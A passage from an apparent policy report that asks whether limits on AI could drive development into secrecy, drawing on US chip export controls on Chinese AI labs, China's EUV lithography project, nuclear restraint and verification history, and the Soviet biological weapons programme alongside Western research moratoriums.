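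None of this shows how far behind China would be without the controls. Its labs might have caught up, or they might have put less effort into using their chips efficiently. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that US agencies accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, while analysts also credited the companies' efficiency. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and official documents, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' answers to offset the shortage of chips. Export controls on chips can be much less effective if the restricted labs can train on the answers of models built with other people's chips.

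### What the November rule might do to Moonshot

The strongest evidence that the controls slow development comes from the labs that depend on foreign data centres. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases. Anonymous sources told Reuters that the company expects this interval to grow to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing power, in a report The Business Times carried on 26 November. That forecast came one week after the rule took effect, and Moonshot may still find other chips.

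The effect of a doubled release interval depends on how good the delayed models are. If each new Moonshot model is still only 64 days behind the frontier when it appears, then with a release every six months, the company's best model is about five months behind on average, because the frontier advances between releases. With a release every year, the average rises to about eight months. If the slower releases bring no more improvement than the old ones did, Moonshot would advance at half its former speed and fall another six months behind every year. Other Chinese labs might overtake it in the meantime, in which case China's lag would grow by less than Moonshot's.

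Z.AI has missed its November target for releasing its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, and the new rule could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later. But one of Reuters' sources attributed part of the delay to American labs' safeguards against distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. On 23 November Z.AI released GLM-5.4 instead, partly working around its shortage of both chips and answers to train on. The model has 750 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and Z.AI says it can match models three or four times its size.

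tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, propose a better way to think about such cases. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, which comes from China's own chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and the use of American models. What matters for a slowdown is how large the gap would become if American labs slowed down, which depends on the homegrown part. The lag on a benchmark mixes the two.

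The next year should allow a reasonable test of the chip controls. If they are working, labs that relied on foreign data centres should slow down more after 17 February than labs that train on Chinese-made chips. If both groups slow equally, better defences against distillation are a more likely explanation. The comparison would be more reliable if researchers knew how many chips each lab had lost and how much it had been distilling, but labs have good reason to conceal both. Steady release dates would not prove that the rule had failed, since a lab can keep to its schedule by releasing a weaker model.

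### China's secret lithography machine

The chip controls may also have driven some Chinese development into secret state programmes. The most advanced chips require extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses light of a very short wavelength to print tiny circuits on silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines, and it has never sold one to China. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Chinese scientists had built a prototype in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. The team included former ASML engineers who had reverse-engineered the company's machines, according to the version of the report in Daily Sabah, *Beijing's secret project recruits ex-Western engineers to reverse-engineer EUV chips* (2025). Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025) adds that they worked under false names and used parts from older ASML equipment.

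The team finished the prototype in early 2025 and was still testing it in December. Asia Times reports that Huawei coordinates a network of firms and state institutes with thousands of engineers. The Chinese government wants the machine to produce chips by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic.

The dates rule out the simplest version of the claim that the AI chip controls caused the project:

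- In 2017 a state institute in Changchun completed a publicly known research project on the main EUV technologies.
- In 2018 the United States began pressing the Netherlands to stop ASML from selling EUV machines to China.
- In about 2019 the Chinese government began the drive for self-sufficiency in semiconductors that led to the prototype. Reuters called it a six-year initiative. China began recruiting chip experts abroad aggressively in the same year.
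- In October 2022 the United States introduced its broad controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment.
- In early 2025 the team completed the prototype.

So the drive was about three years old when the 2022 controls began. The controls could not have started it, but they could have sped it up by making foreign chips scarce and a Chinese alternative more valuable. The earlier block on ASML's machines is a much more plausible cause. China was interested in EUV before anyone denied it the technology, but a government that could buy the machines would have had less reason to hire ASML's former engineers under false names. Reuters dated the wider drive, not the opening of the Shenzhen laboratory, so the laboratory may have started later. Records of its staff and budget before and after October 2022 would show how much the controls sped up the work.

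The tighter controls of 2026 reduce China's access to chips in the short term but give Beijing more reason to speed up development of its own, experts told AFP (*US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs*, Deccan Chronicle, 2026). China's chip development is also no longer very secret. Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, confirmed in October 2026 that China was developing EUV lithography, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026). Later that month, Jo's *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (2026) described China as openly promoting a breakthrough while remaining far behind ASML.

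The lithography project supports one part of the backfire argument, that a government denied a technology it values may try to build it in secret. It is weaker evidence about limits on a country's own AI labs. The United States and the Netherlands denied China a machine that their own companies continued to use, so China had no reason to see the restriction as shared restraint. A limit that bound American and Chinese labs equally would not create the same grievance, though either government might still suspect the other of cheating.

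If the machine works, China could make advanced chips that foreign governments cannot withhold. Export controls would then have slowed Chinese AI in the 2020s but left the United States less able to slow it in the 2030s. An international agreement to limit AI would also be harder to verify, because inspectors could no longer learn how many chips China has from the sales records of a few foreign suppliers.

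## Nuclear research: secrecy, test bans and hidden weapons programmes

Governments have tried to restrain nuclear weapons since 1946, and a few physicists tried earlier. Historians can now read many of the papers that officials kept secret at the time, so they can check whether restraint slowed the work, whether a state carried on in secret, and whether it did so because of the restraint.

### The physicists' silence, 1939–42

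Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee, had been thinking since 1933 about a nuclear chain reaction, in which each atom that splits releases neutrons that split others. When news of uranium fission reached New York in January 1939, he wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on fission. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, replied "Nuts!"

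On 2 February Szilard warned Frédéric Joliot in Paris that a bomb might be possible, and promised to cable if the Americans agreed on secrecy. No cable came for weeks, and in March Joliot's group published its finding that fission releases neutrons. Fermi and Szilard had independently found the same thing but were holding back their papers. At the end of the month Szilard's circle proposed a pact. Authors would send papers to journals to establish who was first, the journals would delay printing them, and laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists promised support, and Niels Bohr agreed despite his doubts.

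Joliot refused. He disliked secrecy on principle and thought a bomb was many years away. He did not believe that everyone would keep to a pact promoted by two refugees, and he feared losing funding for nuclear power research if others published first. A news report had also wrongly convinced his team that the main result was already public in America. A frontier AI lab could give much the same reasons today for not slowing down, apart from the dislike of secrecy.

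On 22 April Joliot's group published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists alerted the British and German governments, and Weart credits the paper with setting off official research in both countries and perhaps in the Soviet Union. In this case governments started programmes because restraint in publishing had failed.

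American physicists did begin withholding results a year later. In spring 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so graphite could serve as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the result secret, but he agreed when George Pegram, a senior Columbia physicist, asked him too. By the summer a committee of physicists was screening American papers on fission, without government help.

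The secrecy probably slowed the German programme. German physicists measured carbon's absorption themselves, got a figure more than twice Fermi's, and gave up on graphite in favour of heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. But the German project was also small. Holloway, a Stanford historian of the Soviet bomb, cites an estimate in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* that only about 1,000 people worked on it. He also says that when the armaments minister asked Werner Heisenberg in 1942 how much money he needed, Heisenberg named a very small sum.

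Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist in military service, noticed that American journals had stopped publishing new papers on nuclear physics. From this he correctly concluded that the Americans had a secret project, according to The New York Review of Books. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. Once the West had a bomb, he warned, "there will be no time to decide who was guilty" of abandoning the work.

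Soviet spies had already told Moscow far more than Flyorov's letter did. In October 1941 John Cairncross, a British official spying for the Soviet Union, passed on a secret British report which concluded that about 25 pounds of enriched uranium would make a bomb. According to Holloway, Moscow did nothing with it. The German army was approaching the city, and Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap. Flyorov wrote his letter six months later, and Stalin may never have seen it, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*.

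Stalin ordered a small uranium project on 28 September 1942. Holloway says that information about German work had by then reached Stalin through another channel, and that Abram Ioffe, a senior physicist, drafted the order. Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina (2025), in *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory*, attribute the order to advice from several scientists and a brief from Beria on foreign research. Soviet interest also predated the letter. The Academy of Sciences set up a uranium commission in July 1940, and in February 1941 a physicist named Maslov urged the defence commissar to pursue military uses.

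The silence therefore added at most one more reason to start a project that Soviet scientists already wanted and spies had shown to be feasible. The Americans held back only publications, while their research continued and grew. If they had stopped the research too, their journals would have looked the same, and Flyorov might have drawn the same conclusion. A government that gives up research and wants its rivals to believe that it has done so needs to give them evidence other than a lack of publications.

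### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy. Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented the plan. He insisted that violators face "immediate and certain" punishment that no member of the Security Council could veto, according to *International Control*, a US Department of Energy history. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, instead proposed a convention to prohibit atomic weapons. In December ten of the commission's twelve members voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

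Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. The plan began with a survey of Soviet uranium resources, before the United States had revealed anything comparable, so Washington could have taken the information and walked away. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have exposed a weaker Soviet Union to attack. Many American officials valued their monopoly on the bomb and expected it to last for years.

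By then the Soviet programme was well under way. Stalin had turned the small wartime project into a crash programme on 20 August 1945, two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima and ten months before Baruch spoke. In January 1946 he told its scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, to spare no expense. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the project, most of them in mining, prospecting or construction.

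Soviet documents show that in November 1946 the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, got Stalin's approval to propose permanent international control with inspection bodies. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, this does not mean either man thought an agreement possible or desirable. Stalin wanted to deny the Americans any political gain from their monopoly, which gave him a reason to sound constructive. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up building a bomb.

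The Baruch Plan never came into force, so it cannot have driven the Soviet programme into secrecy. Its failure is better evidence that governments will not accept limits that leave a rival ahead. China might reject a freeze on frontier AI for the same reason.

The Americans also tried to slow the Soviet Union by controlling its supply of uranium and thorium. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, claimed in December 1945 that the United States controlled about 90% of the world's uranium and thorium. In August 1945 Soviet leaders did not know where they would get enough uranium, Holloway says, but in 1946 they found large deposits in their zone of Germany. Scarcity may have delayed the first Soviet bomb test, which took place in August 1949, but uranium turned out to be much less rare than Groves believed.

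### The testing moratorium and the 1963 treaty

According to the National Security Archive, the Soviet Union's announcement in March 1958 that it would stop nuclear tests put Washington under great political pressure to respond. From November that year the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain refrained from testing while they negotiated a permanent ban. The talks stalled over how to verify a ban on underground explosions. The Soviet Union opposed inspections on its territory, partly because spies might discover that it had exaggerated the size of its arsenal, according to Bowdoin College's *Beneath the Surface* (2023).

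On 31 August 1961 the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing, and began the next day. A week later, in *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 11–11–61* (Office of the Historian, 1961), American intelligence analysts wrote that the Soviet Union had been preparing its test sites for many months, in case it decided to test, and had probably made the final decision in late July. They attributed the decision to military demand for new designs, especially for missile defence, and to the Berlin crisis. They thought Soviet leaders had probably expected in the spring that the United States would resume first, and they did not rule out secret Soviet tests during the moratorium.

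The moratorium stopped nuclear explosions for almost three years, but the usual public counts suggest that it merely postponed them.

| Period | American tests | Soviet tests | Combined yearly average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1955–58, before the moratorium | 145 | 65 | 53 |
| 1959–60, during it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1961–62, mostly after it | 106 | 138 | 122 |
| 1964–67, after the 1963 treaty | 173 | 58 | 58 |

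The countries averaged 61 tests a year over the two quiet years and the two that followed, more than before the moratorium. They had also hurried to test before it began. The United States went from 32 tests in 1957 to 77 in 1958. Test counts are an imperfect measure of progress, since designers can learn more from one well-designed test than from several routine ones. Still, weapons designers kept working during the pause and had a backlog of designs to try when it ended.

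The moratorium led the Soviet Union to prepare for further tests in secret, because it could hardly prepare openly for something it had promised not to do. But the Soviet weapons programme itself was much older, and without the moratorium testing would have continued in the open.

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which governments could detect from a distance. Underground tests remained legal as long as their radioactive debris stayed within the country's borders. The superpowers moved their testing underground and carried out slightly more tests a year than in the late 1950s. The treaty greatly reduced fallout, a large benefit to public health, but hardly slowed weapons development. Neither side needed a secret programme, because it could legally continue testing underground.

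Some underground tests leaked radioactive debris. Debris that crossed a border was a "technical violation" of the test ban, but a gentlemen's agreement spared both superpowers public criticism over such breaches, according to the National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013). Better detection would not have changed much, because governments already had the evidence and chose not to use it.

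### Hidden programmes under the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, allows five countries to have nuclear weapons. The other members promise not to acquire any and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). If one of them wants a bomb, it therefore has to hide its programme or leave the treaty.

According to Switzer's (2024) review of *Seeking the Bomb*, the political scientist Vipin Narang found that ten states tried to build nuclear weapons in secret and only South Africa succeeded. South Africa was then outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it joined in 1991 after dismantling its bombs. Israel, Pakistan and North Korea also succeeded, but Narang classes them separately, as cases of "sheltered pursuit", because a major power that could have stopped them chose not to. For North Korea, that power was China.

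The programmes inside the treaty ended in different ways:

- Iraq nearly built a bomb while inspectors were visiting the country. Some of the secret work took place in buildings next to the facilities they inspected. Outsiders discovered the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991.
- Libya secretly bought equipment for enriching uranium, and gave up the programme in 2003 after talks with the United States and Britain.
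- North Korea admitted inspectors in 1992, and they found that it had processed more plutonium than it had declared. A 1994 agreement with the United States blocked its use of the Yongbyon reactor to make plutonium for weapons, but North Korea secretly pursued enriched uranium instead. It left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

A success rate of one in ten is encouraging, but the figure depends on how North Korea is classified. If North Korea counts as a hidden programme, because it deceived inspectors while it belonged to the treaty, the rate rises to two in eleven. Switzer considers Narang's theory a rule of thumb rather than a testable statistical model. A successful programme might also have stayed secret and so be missing from the count. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, thinks there are probably few such cases, because a state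 that wants its bombs to deter enemies or bring prestige has good reason to reveal them.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably pushed some work into secrecy. Without it, Iraq or Libya could have worked more openly, though they would still have risked foreign attack. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, ten years before inspectors learned what Iraq was hiding. But the treaty did not create the desire for the bomb, which states wanted because they felt threatened or sought power over their neighbours. It changed how they pursued the bomb, and most of those that hid their programmes failed.

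Delaying a weapons programme could also be enough to stop it. *Nuclear Proliferation Is Nuclear Strategy* (Shaw, 2022), another review of Narang's book, sums up a generation of research as finding that nothing stops a state determined to get nuclear weapons. Narang therefore recommends slowing programmes until politics changes and encouraging domestic opposition to the bomb. Sweden and Switzerland both pursued a nuclear option until the late 1960s and dropped it because of domestic disagreement over whether to go ahead. However, Shaw points out that Narang studied only states that had seriously considered nuclear weapons, so his cases don't show how many others never considered them because of the treaty.

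### What inspectors caught and missed

Baker compared the methods governments used to verify nuclear agreements. The strongest system of each type had no known major failure, while earlier, weaker systems missed several violations.

| System | What inspectors or sensors covered | Known record |
|---|---|---|
| Basic IAEA safeguards, from the early 1970s | Nuclear material and facilities that states had declared | No known attempt to divert a bomb's worth of material from a safeguarded facility, but inspectors missed secret facilities in Iraq, Libya, Iran and Syria |
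| Safeguards with an Additional Protocol, from the late 1990s | Undeclared sites as well | Inspectors found undeclared nuclear activity in Iran; almost no other state is known to have tested the system |
| American and Soviet or Russian missile treaties with inspections | Declared weapons, with satellites watching for others | One allegation of serious secret cheating, a banned Russian missile that the United States detected |
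| The international test-monitoring network | Explosions, through about 300 sensor stations | Sensors detected all six known North Korean tests |

Under basic safeguards, inspectors counted and measured material at declared plants. They did this well, but states that wanted to cheat built undeclared plants. Some negotiators had assumed that national intelligence agencies would find and report secret facilities. Others thought that no government would let inspectors go anywhere they wanted. Iraq's programme changed their minds, and the Additional Protocol now allows inspectors to take samples almost anywhere in a country.

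A record without major failures is less impressive when few states have tried to cheat. But states may not try because they expect to be caught, as Baker notes of the missile treaties. The IAEA also works slowly. In 2021 it was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states with the stronger agreements had undeclared nuclear activities. Its inspectors still depend on tips from intelligence agencies to know where to look.

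### Which lessons carry over to AI

Inspectors track uranium and plutonium because making weapon-grade material is the hardest part of building a bomb. Baker thinks inspectors could track advanced chips in a similar way, since large training runs need thousands of them. He argues that with enough preparation, the main difficulties would be no worse than those nuclear negotiators overcame. Governments would need ways to inspect chips without exposing companies' secrets. They would also need to start with a limited system and strengthen it later, as they did with all the strongest nuclear systems. His argument applies only to AI development that uses very large numbers of specialised chips.

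Chips are harder to track than plutonium because they emit no radiation and ordinary businesses own large numbers of them. Compute limits would also go out of date much faster than plutonium limits. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for one bomb, and critics say the real amount could be two to eight times smaller. If algorithmic efficiency keeps rising sixfold a year, a compute threshold would be eight times too high after about 14 months. The American attempt to corner uranium is also a warning against relying on chip export controls, because a rival can look for its own supplies.

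Nuclear history cannot test an important claim in the backfire argument, that limits on private companies would move their work into state laboratories. As Zaidi and Dafoe point out, states controlled and funded nuclear technology in its first decades, whereas private companies now lead in AI. American fission research did move from universities into a state programme after 1940, but because of the war, not because physicists had stopped publishing. The nuclear cases do show that governments will keep developing a technology in secret if they want it badly enough. In most of these cases, the government already wanted the technology before anyone tried to impose restraint.

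AI is also a commercial product. Countries that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave up bombs and kept nuclear power, but a limit on frontier AI would restrict the same models that companies sell, so it would cost more to obey. Zaidi and Dafoe add that more nuclear weapons bring little strategic value once a country can retaliate after any attack, while AI has no obvious point at which more capability stops being useful. But a state that hides its best model gives up the income from selling it.

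Narang's success rate for hidden nuclear programmes is a poor guide to AI. Most of the states that hid their programmes were too weak to build a bomb openly without risking attack or severe sanctions. Narang calls building openly "sprinting" and thinks only major powers can do this. The United States and China could both sprint towards more powerful AI, and they would have reason to hide only if they had agreed to a limit. They could also survive being caught more easily than Iraq or Libya. A state that uses AI for espionage or cyberattacks gains by keeping its abilities secret, so Baker's reason for thinking that few nuclear programmes stayed hidden applies less strongly to AI.

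During the test moratorium, the superpowers stopped nuclear explosions but continued the work that led up to them, and testing surged when the moratorium ended. The lesson applies at least as strongly to AI, where a pause that covered only large training runs could end the same way.

The failure of basic safeguards is just as relevant to AI. If an agreement let inspectors visit only registered data centres, a determined government could still build an unregistered one, much as Iraq built undeclared laboratories. The Soviet Union could hide its biological weapons programme even more easily, because the treaty banning such weapons provided for no routine inspections.

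## Biological research: the weapons ban, the Soviet programme and scientists' moratoriums

The Soviet biological weapons programme is the closest historical match to the backfire argument. The United States renounced these weapons in 1969 and governments agreed to ban them in 1972, but the Soviet Union secretly built the largest programme of its kind. Scientists and research funders have also restrained biological research without a treaty, with much less evasion.

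### Nixon's renunciation and a ban without inspectors

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its research to defences such as vaccines. In *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, Nixon (1969) said germ warfare had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences". American officials also doubted that the weapons had much military use, and the country had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The United States destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972.

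The renunciation left some room for interpretation. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), the top-secret order behind the announcement, still allowed research into offensive uses when it was needed to prepare defences. An outsider would have found it hard to tell whether such research was meant for attack or defence.

In July 1969, Britain proposed a treaty banning only biological weapons. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological*, the Soviet Union wanted to ban chemical weapons at the same time and warned that a separate treaty might intensify the chemical arms race. It dropped its objection on 30 March 1971. American and Soviet negotiators then agreed on a text, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972. It came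 into force in March 1975.

The British draft had been stricter. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, notes that the two superpowers removed the draft's ban on research and its provisions for on-site inspection. Under the final text, governments may keep dangerous microbes for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", so a vaccine institute and a weapons institute can have much the same stocks and equipment. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Russia made the first such complaint in 2022, against the United States over laboratories in Ukraine.

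### Biopreparat

Leitenberg, a researcher at the University of Maryland, published a long history of the Soviet programme with Raymond Zilinskas in 2012. Russia keeps the official archives closed, so the two relied heavily on interviews, including about a dozen with former weapons scientists, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. Leitenberg says the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the programme at the end of 1971, a few months before the Soviet Union signed the convention.

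Much of the new work went to Biopreparat, which looked like part of the civilian biotechnology industry. In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, Zilinskas (2016) writes that it actually answered to a directorate of the military's General Staff. A top-secret edict ordered its creation in 1971, and the Soviet Union built most of it after signing the convention.

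Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities in the programme, spread across Biopreparat and the ministries of defence, agriculture and health. At least seven or eight plants were ready to start making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, gives a similar count of five military facilities and nearly 50 institutes and plants under civilian cover. The programme employed tens of thousands of people at its peak, according to *book details soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012).

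Biopreparat hid its purpose from most of its staff. Local people heard that its institutes did civilian work, and a small part of the work was civilian. Employees with a higher clearance were told that they were helping to defend the country against germ warfare. Only those with the highest clearance officially knew that the aim was to build weapons. At one institute with 4,200 staff, about 30 people had that clearance, though many of the others must have guessed the aim.

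In April 1979 anthrax broke out in the city of Sverdlovsk, downwind of a military biological facility, and killed at least 68 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) publishes internal papers that show the cover-up continuing more than a decade later. In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry suggested telling Western governments that the accident was under investigation. The defence minister objected that sharing information would contradict earlier Soviet claims never to have had biological weapons, and the Foreign Ministry backed down the next day.

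Western governments had suspected a weapons programme since the outbreak, but they learned its scale only from defectors. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's main institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989. Leitenberg says American and British leaders and officials then pressed the Soviet government as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, knew about the programme and repeatedly denied it. Soviet officials also lied to one another, and Hoffman describes a memo to Gorbachev as a very selective account.

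Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, publicly admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, defected that autumn. In September 1992 Russia promised the United States and Britain access to its military biological laboratories, but the talks on arranging the visits had collapsed by 1996. Three of those laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg testified to Congress in 2014, and Russia now denies that the offensive programme ever existed.

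### Whether the ban caused the programme

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since 1928, and its leaders approved the expansion before they signed the convention. This makes it harder to blame the convention for the expansion. However, the leaders already knew a ban was coming, because they had agreed to negotiate one nine months earlier.

The main push for the expansion came from scientists who wanted money for genetics. By the late 1960s the weapons programme had stalled, and one of its scientists, Igor Domaradskij, later said the military had considered ending it. Soviet biology was far behind the West because Stalin and his successor, Nikita Khrushchev, had suppressed genetics for decades. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist with access to the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wanted to catch up. In 1970 or early 1971, according to Zilinskas, Ovchinnikov wrote to the Central Committee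 that the country needed modern biotechnology for biological weapons. He supposedly said that the Party would never pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support".

That quotation may be apocryphal, and the account of the letter comes from Pasechnik, who heard about it from friends and never read it. But nearly all the former weapons scientists Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed considered Ovchinnikov the most influential person behind the decision.

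Zilinskas lists six factors in the decision:

- an existing weapons programme with its own defenders
- a civilian industry that could provide cover
- lobbying by scientists
- the military's habit of copying Western technology
- the General Staff's view of the balance of power with the United States and China
- a good chance of keeping the work secret

The convention matters mainly to the last factor on the list, because it had no inspections, which made secrecy easier to keep. The list does not include resentment of the ban.

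American restraint could have influenced the Soviet decision in either direction. Zilinskas thinks Nixon's announcement might have strengthened the Soviet officials who saw no need for biological weapons. But he also thinks the General Staff wanted weapons its enemies did not know about and could not defend against, and an enemy that had closed its own programme was easier to surprise. If that was the motive, the Soviet Union was exploiting American restraint. The backfire argument usually assumes instead that a government carries on because it fears its rivals have not stopped.

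Soviet leaders may have shared that fear, and American intelligence gave them grounds for it. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. Leitenberg says that after Nixon's announcement they also used a double agent to tell the Soviets that the United States was secretly continuing an offensive programme. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the operation ended by the middle of that year. In *Polyakov's Run*, Garthoff (2000) asked whether American intelligence had been a little too clever.

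In their history, Leitenberg and Zilinskas called the operation "a horrendous mistake". The Bangor Daily News quotes them as writing that it may have led to a massive expansion of Soviet work on anthrax. But in 2014 Leitenberg told Congress that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the convention. He based this on interviews with former Soviet officials and senior figures in the programme, and said he had found no mention of the American messages in the Central Committee papers he had seen. Those papers date from 1986 to 1992, so they are weak evidence about a decision made in 1971. Both statements can be true if the deception affected how much anthrax the Soviet Union made but not whether it violated the convention.

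KGB officers told scientists in the secret Soviet laboratories that the United States was still developing biological weapons in violation of the ban, so the Soviet Union had to do the same. Soviet spies never found such a programme, and Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known the claim was false. He adds that military intelligence often exaggerated American strength, which helped the generals win funding for projects they favoured.

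The evidence best fits the view that influential Soviet scientists and generals wanted the programme regardless of the convention, which changed how they hid it. Moscow could point to its signature when other governments asked questions, but the treaty also made exposure more damaging, so officials classified the programme even more highly than nuclear weapons. Without a treaty, the Soviet Union would probably have pursued much the same research, perhaps with less effort to disguise it as civilian. Records of the 1971 decision could overturn this conclusion if Russia released them.

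### The moratorium on recombinant DNA

While the Soviet Union was building Biopreparat, Western biologists were postponing some experiments with the same new methods. In 1972 and 1973 American researchers learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter that asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment with this "recombinant" DNA. One kind might have made bacteria more poisonous or harder to treat, and the other used genes from animal viruses. Scientists could continue most other work.

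The moratorium lasted about seven months, with no known breaches. In February 1975 about 140 scientists, including some from the Soviet Union, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the research, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments, but kept a few experiments off limits. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, issued guidelines based on these recommendations. The guidelines were mandatory for scientists with NIH grants but voluntary for companies. The NIH began to relax them a few years later, as researchers became more confident that most of the work was safe.

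The moratorium Berg and his colleagues asked for was fairly easy to accept, because it was short and covered a small part of a young field. It also helped that academic scientists build their careers on publications, since a geneticist could not have published a forbidden experiment without admitting the breach.

Scientists complied less reliably when more was at stake. In 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing other teams to clone the insulin gene, used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet approved. They destroyed the material and repeated the work, and the public learned of the breach only months later. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, went to Israel and Italy to try gene therapy on two patients without his university's approval. The NIH penalised him, but its control over his grants had not stopped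 him from working abroad.

Soviet leaders had approved the turn to genetic engineering more than two years before Berg's 1974 letter, so the moratorium did not cause it. Both grew out of Western discoveries. Aleksandr Baev, a prominent Soviet biologist who promoted the new methods, wrote that work by Berg, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, all of whom signed the letter, had opened the era of recombinant DNA. Their public warning might later have helped Soviet planners argue that the technology had military uses, but Zilinskas does not name it as an influence.

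The moratorium did not restrain the Soviet programme either. One of the programme's aims was to make bacteria resistant to antibiotics, which Berg's group had asked scientists not to do.

### The pause on gain-of-function funding

The gain-of-function research that worries governments gives a virus or microbe new abilities that could make it more dangerous. In January 2012, after two teams made a bird flu virus spread more easily between mammals, leading flu researchers agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days. They extended the moratorium to about a year.

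On 17 October 2014 the US government went further and stopped new federal funding for projects that it expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible through the air in mammals. It also asked scientists who already had funding, from any source, to stop voluntarily. Tests on naturally occurring viruses could continue unless researchers expected them to have the same effect. The NIH halted 21 projects and later made exceptions for 10 of them. In December 2017 the government replaced the pause with a special review of the riskiest proposals before they received funding.

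A pause on federal money could not stop work that other governments or private donors paid for. Laboratories in China and Europe had the skills to continue it, but there seems to be no good count of projects that moved abroad because of the pause. The pause affected only 21 projects at the start, so the shift would have been small even if all of them had moved.

The best-known foreign case is a poor example of such a move, because the grant involved began several months before the pause. Under that grant, the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China received NIH money through EcoHealth Alliance, an American nonprofit. In 2016 the NIH decided that the pause did not cover the planned experiments, on condition that the researchers stop and report if an altered virus grew much better than the original. Critics still considered the work gain-of-function research. In 2021 the NIH said that EcoHealth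 had failed to report one result promptly, which EcoHealth disputed. The difficulty in this case was deciding which experiments the pause covered, and the NIH depended on the researchers to report their own results.

### Why some restraint held

| Restraint | Who checked | Military value to those restrained | What the work could pass as | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American renunciation, from 1969 | No foreign inspectors, though Congress and the press could ask questions | Low, in American officials' view | Defensive research | No good evidence of a later offensive programme |
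| Biological Weapons Convention in the Soviet Union | Nobody from outside until 1991 | High, in the view of influential generals | Vaccine and drug research | Violated until at least 1992 |
| Recombinant DNA moratorium, 1974–75 | Other scientists, mainly through publications | None to the academics who took part | Ordinary genetics | No known breach |
| Gain-of-function funding pause, 2014–17 | The NIH, mainly through grant reports | Little | Ordinary virology | Projects stopped, with many exceptions and disputes over coverage |

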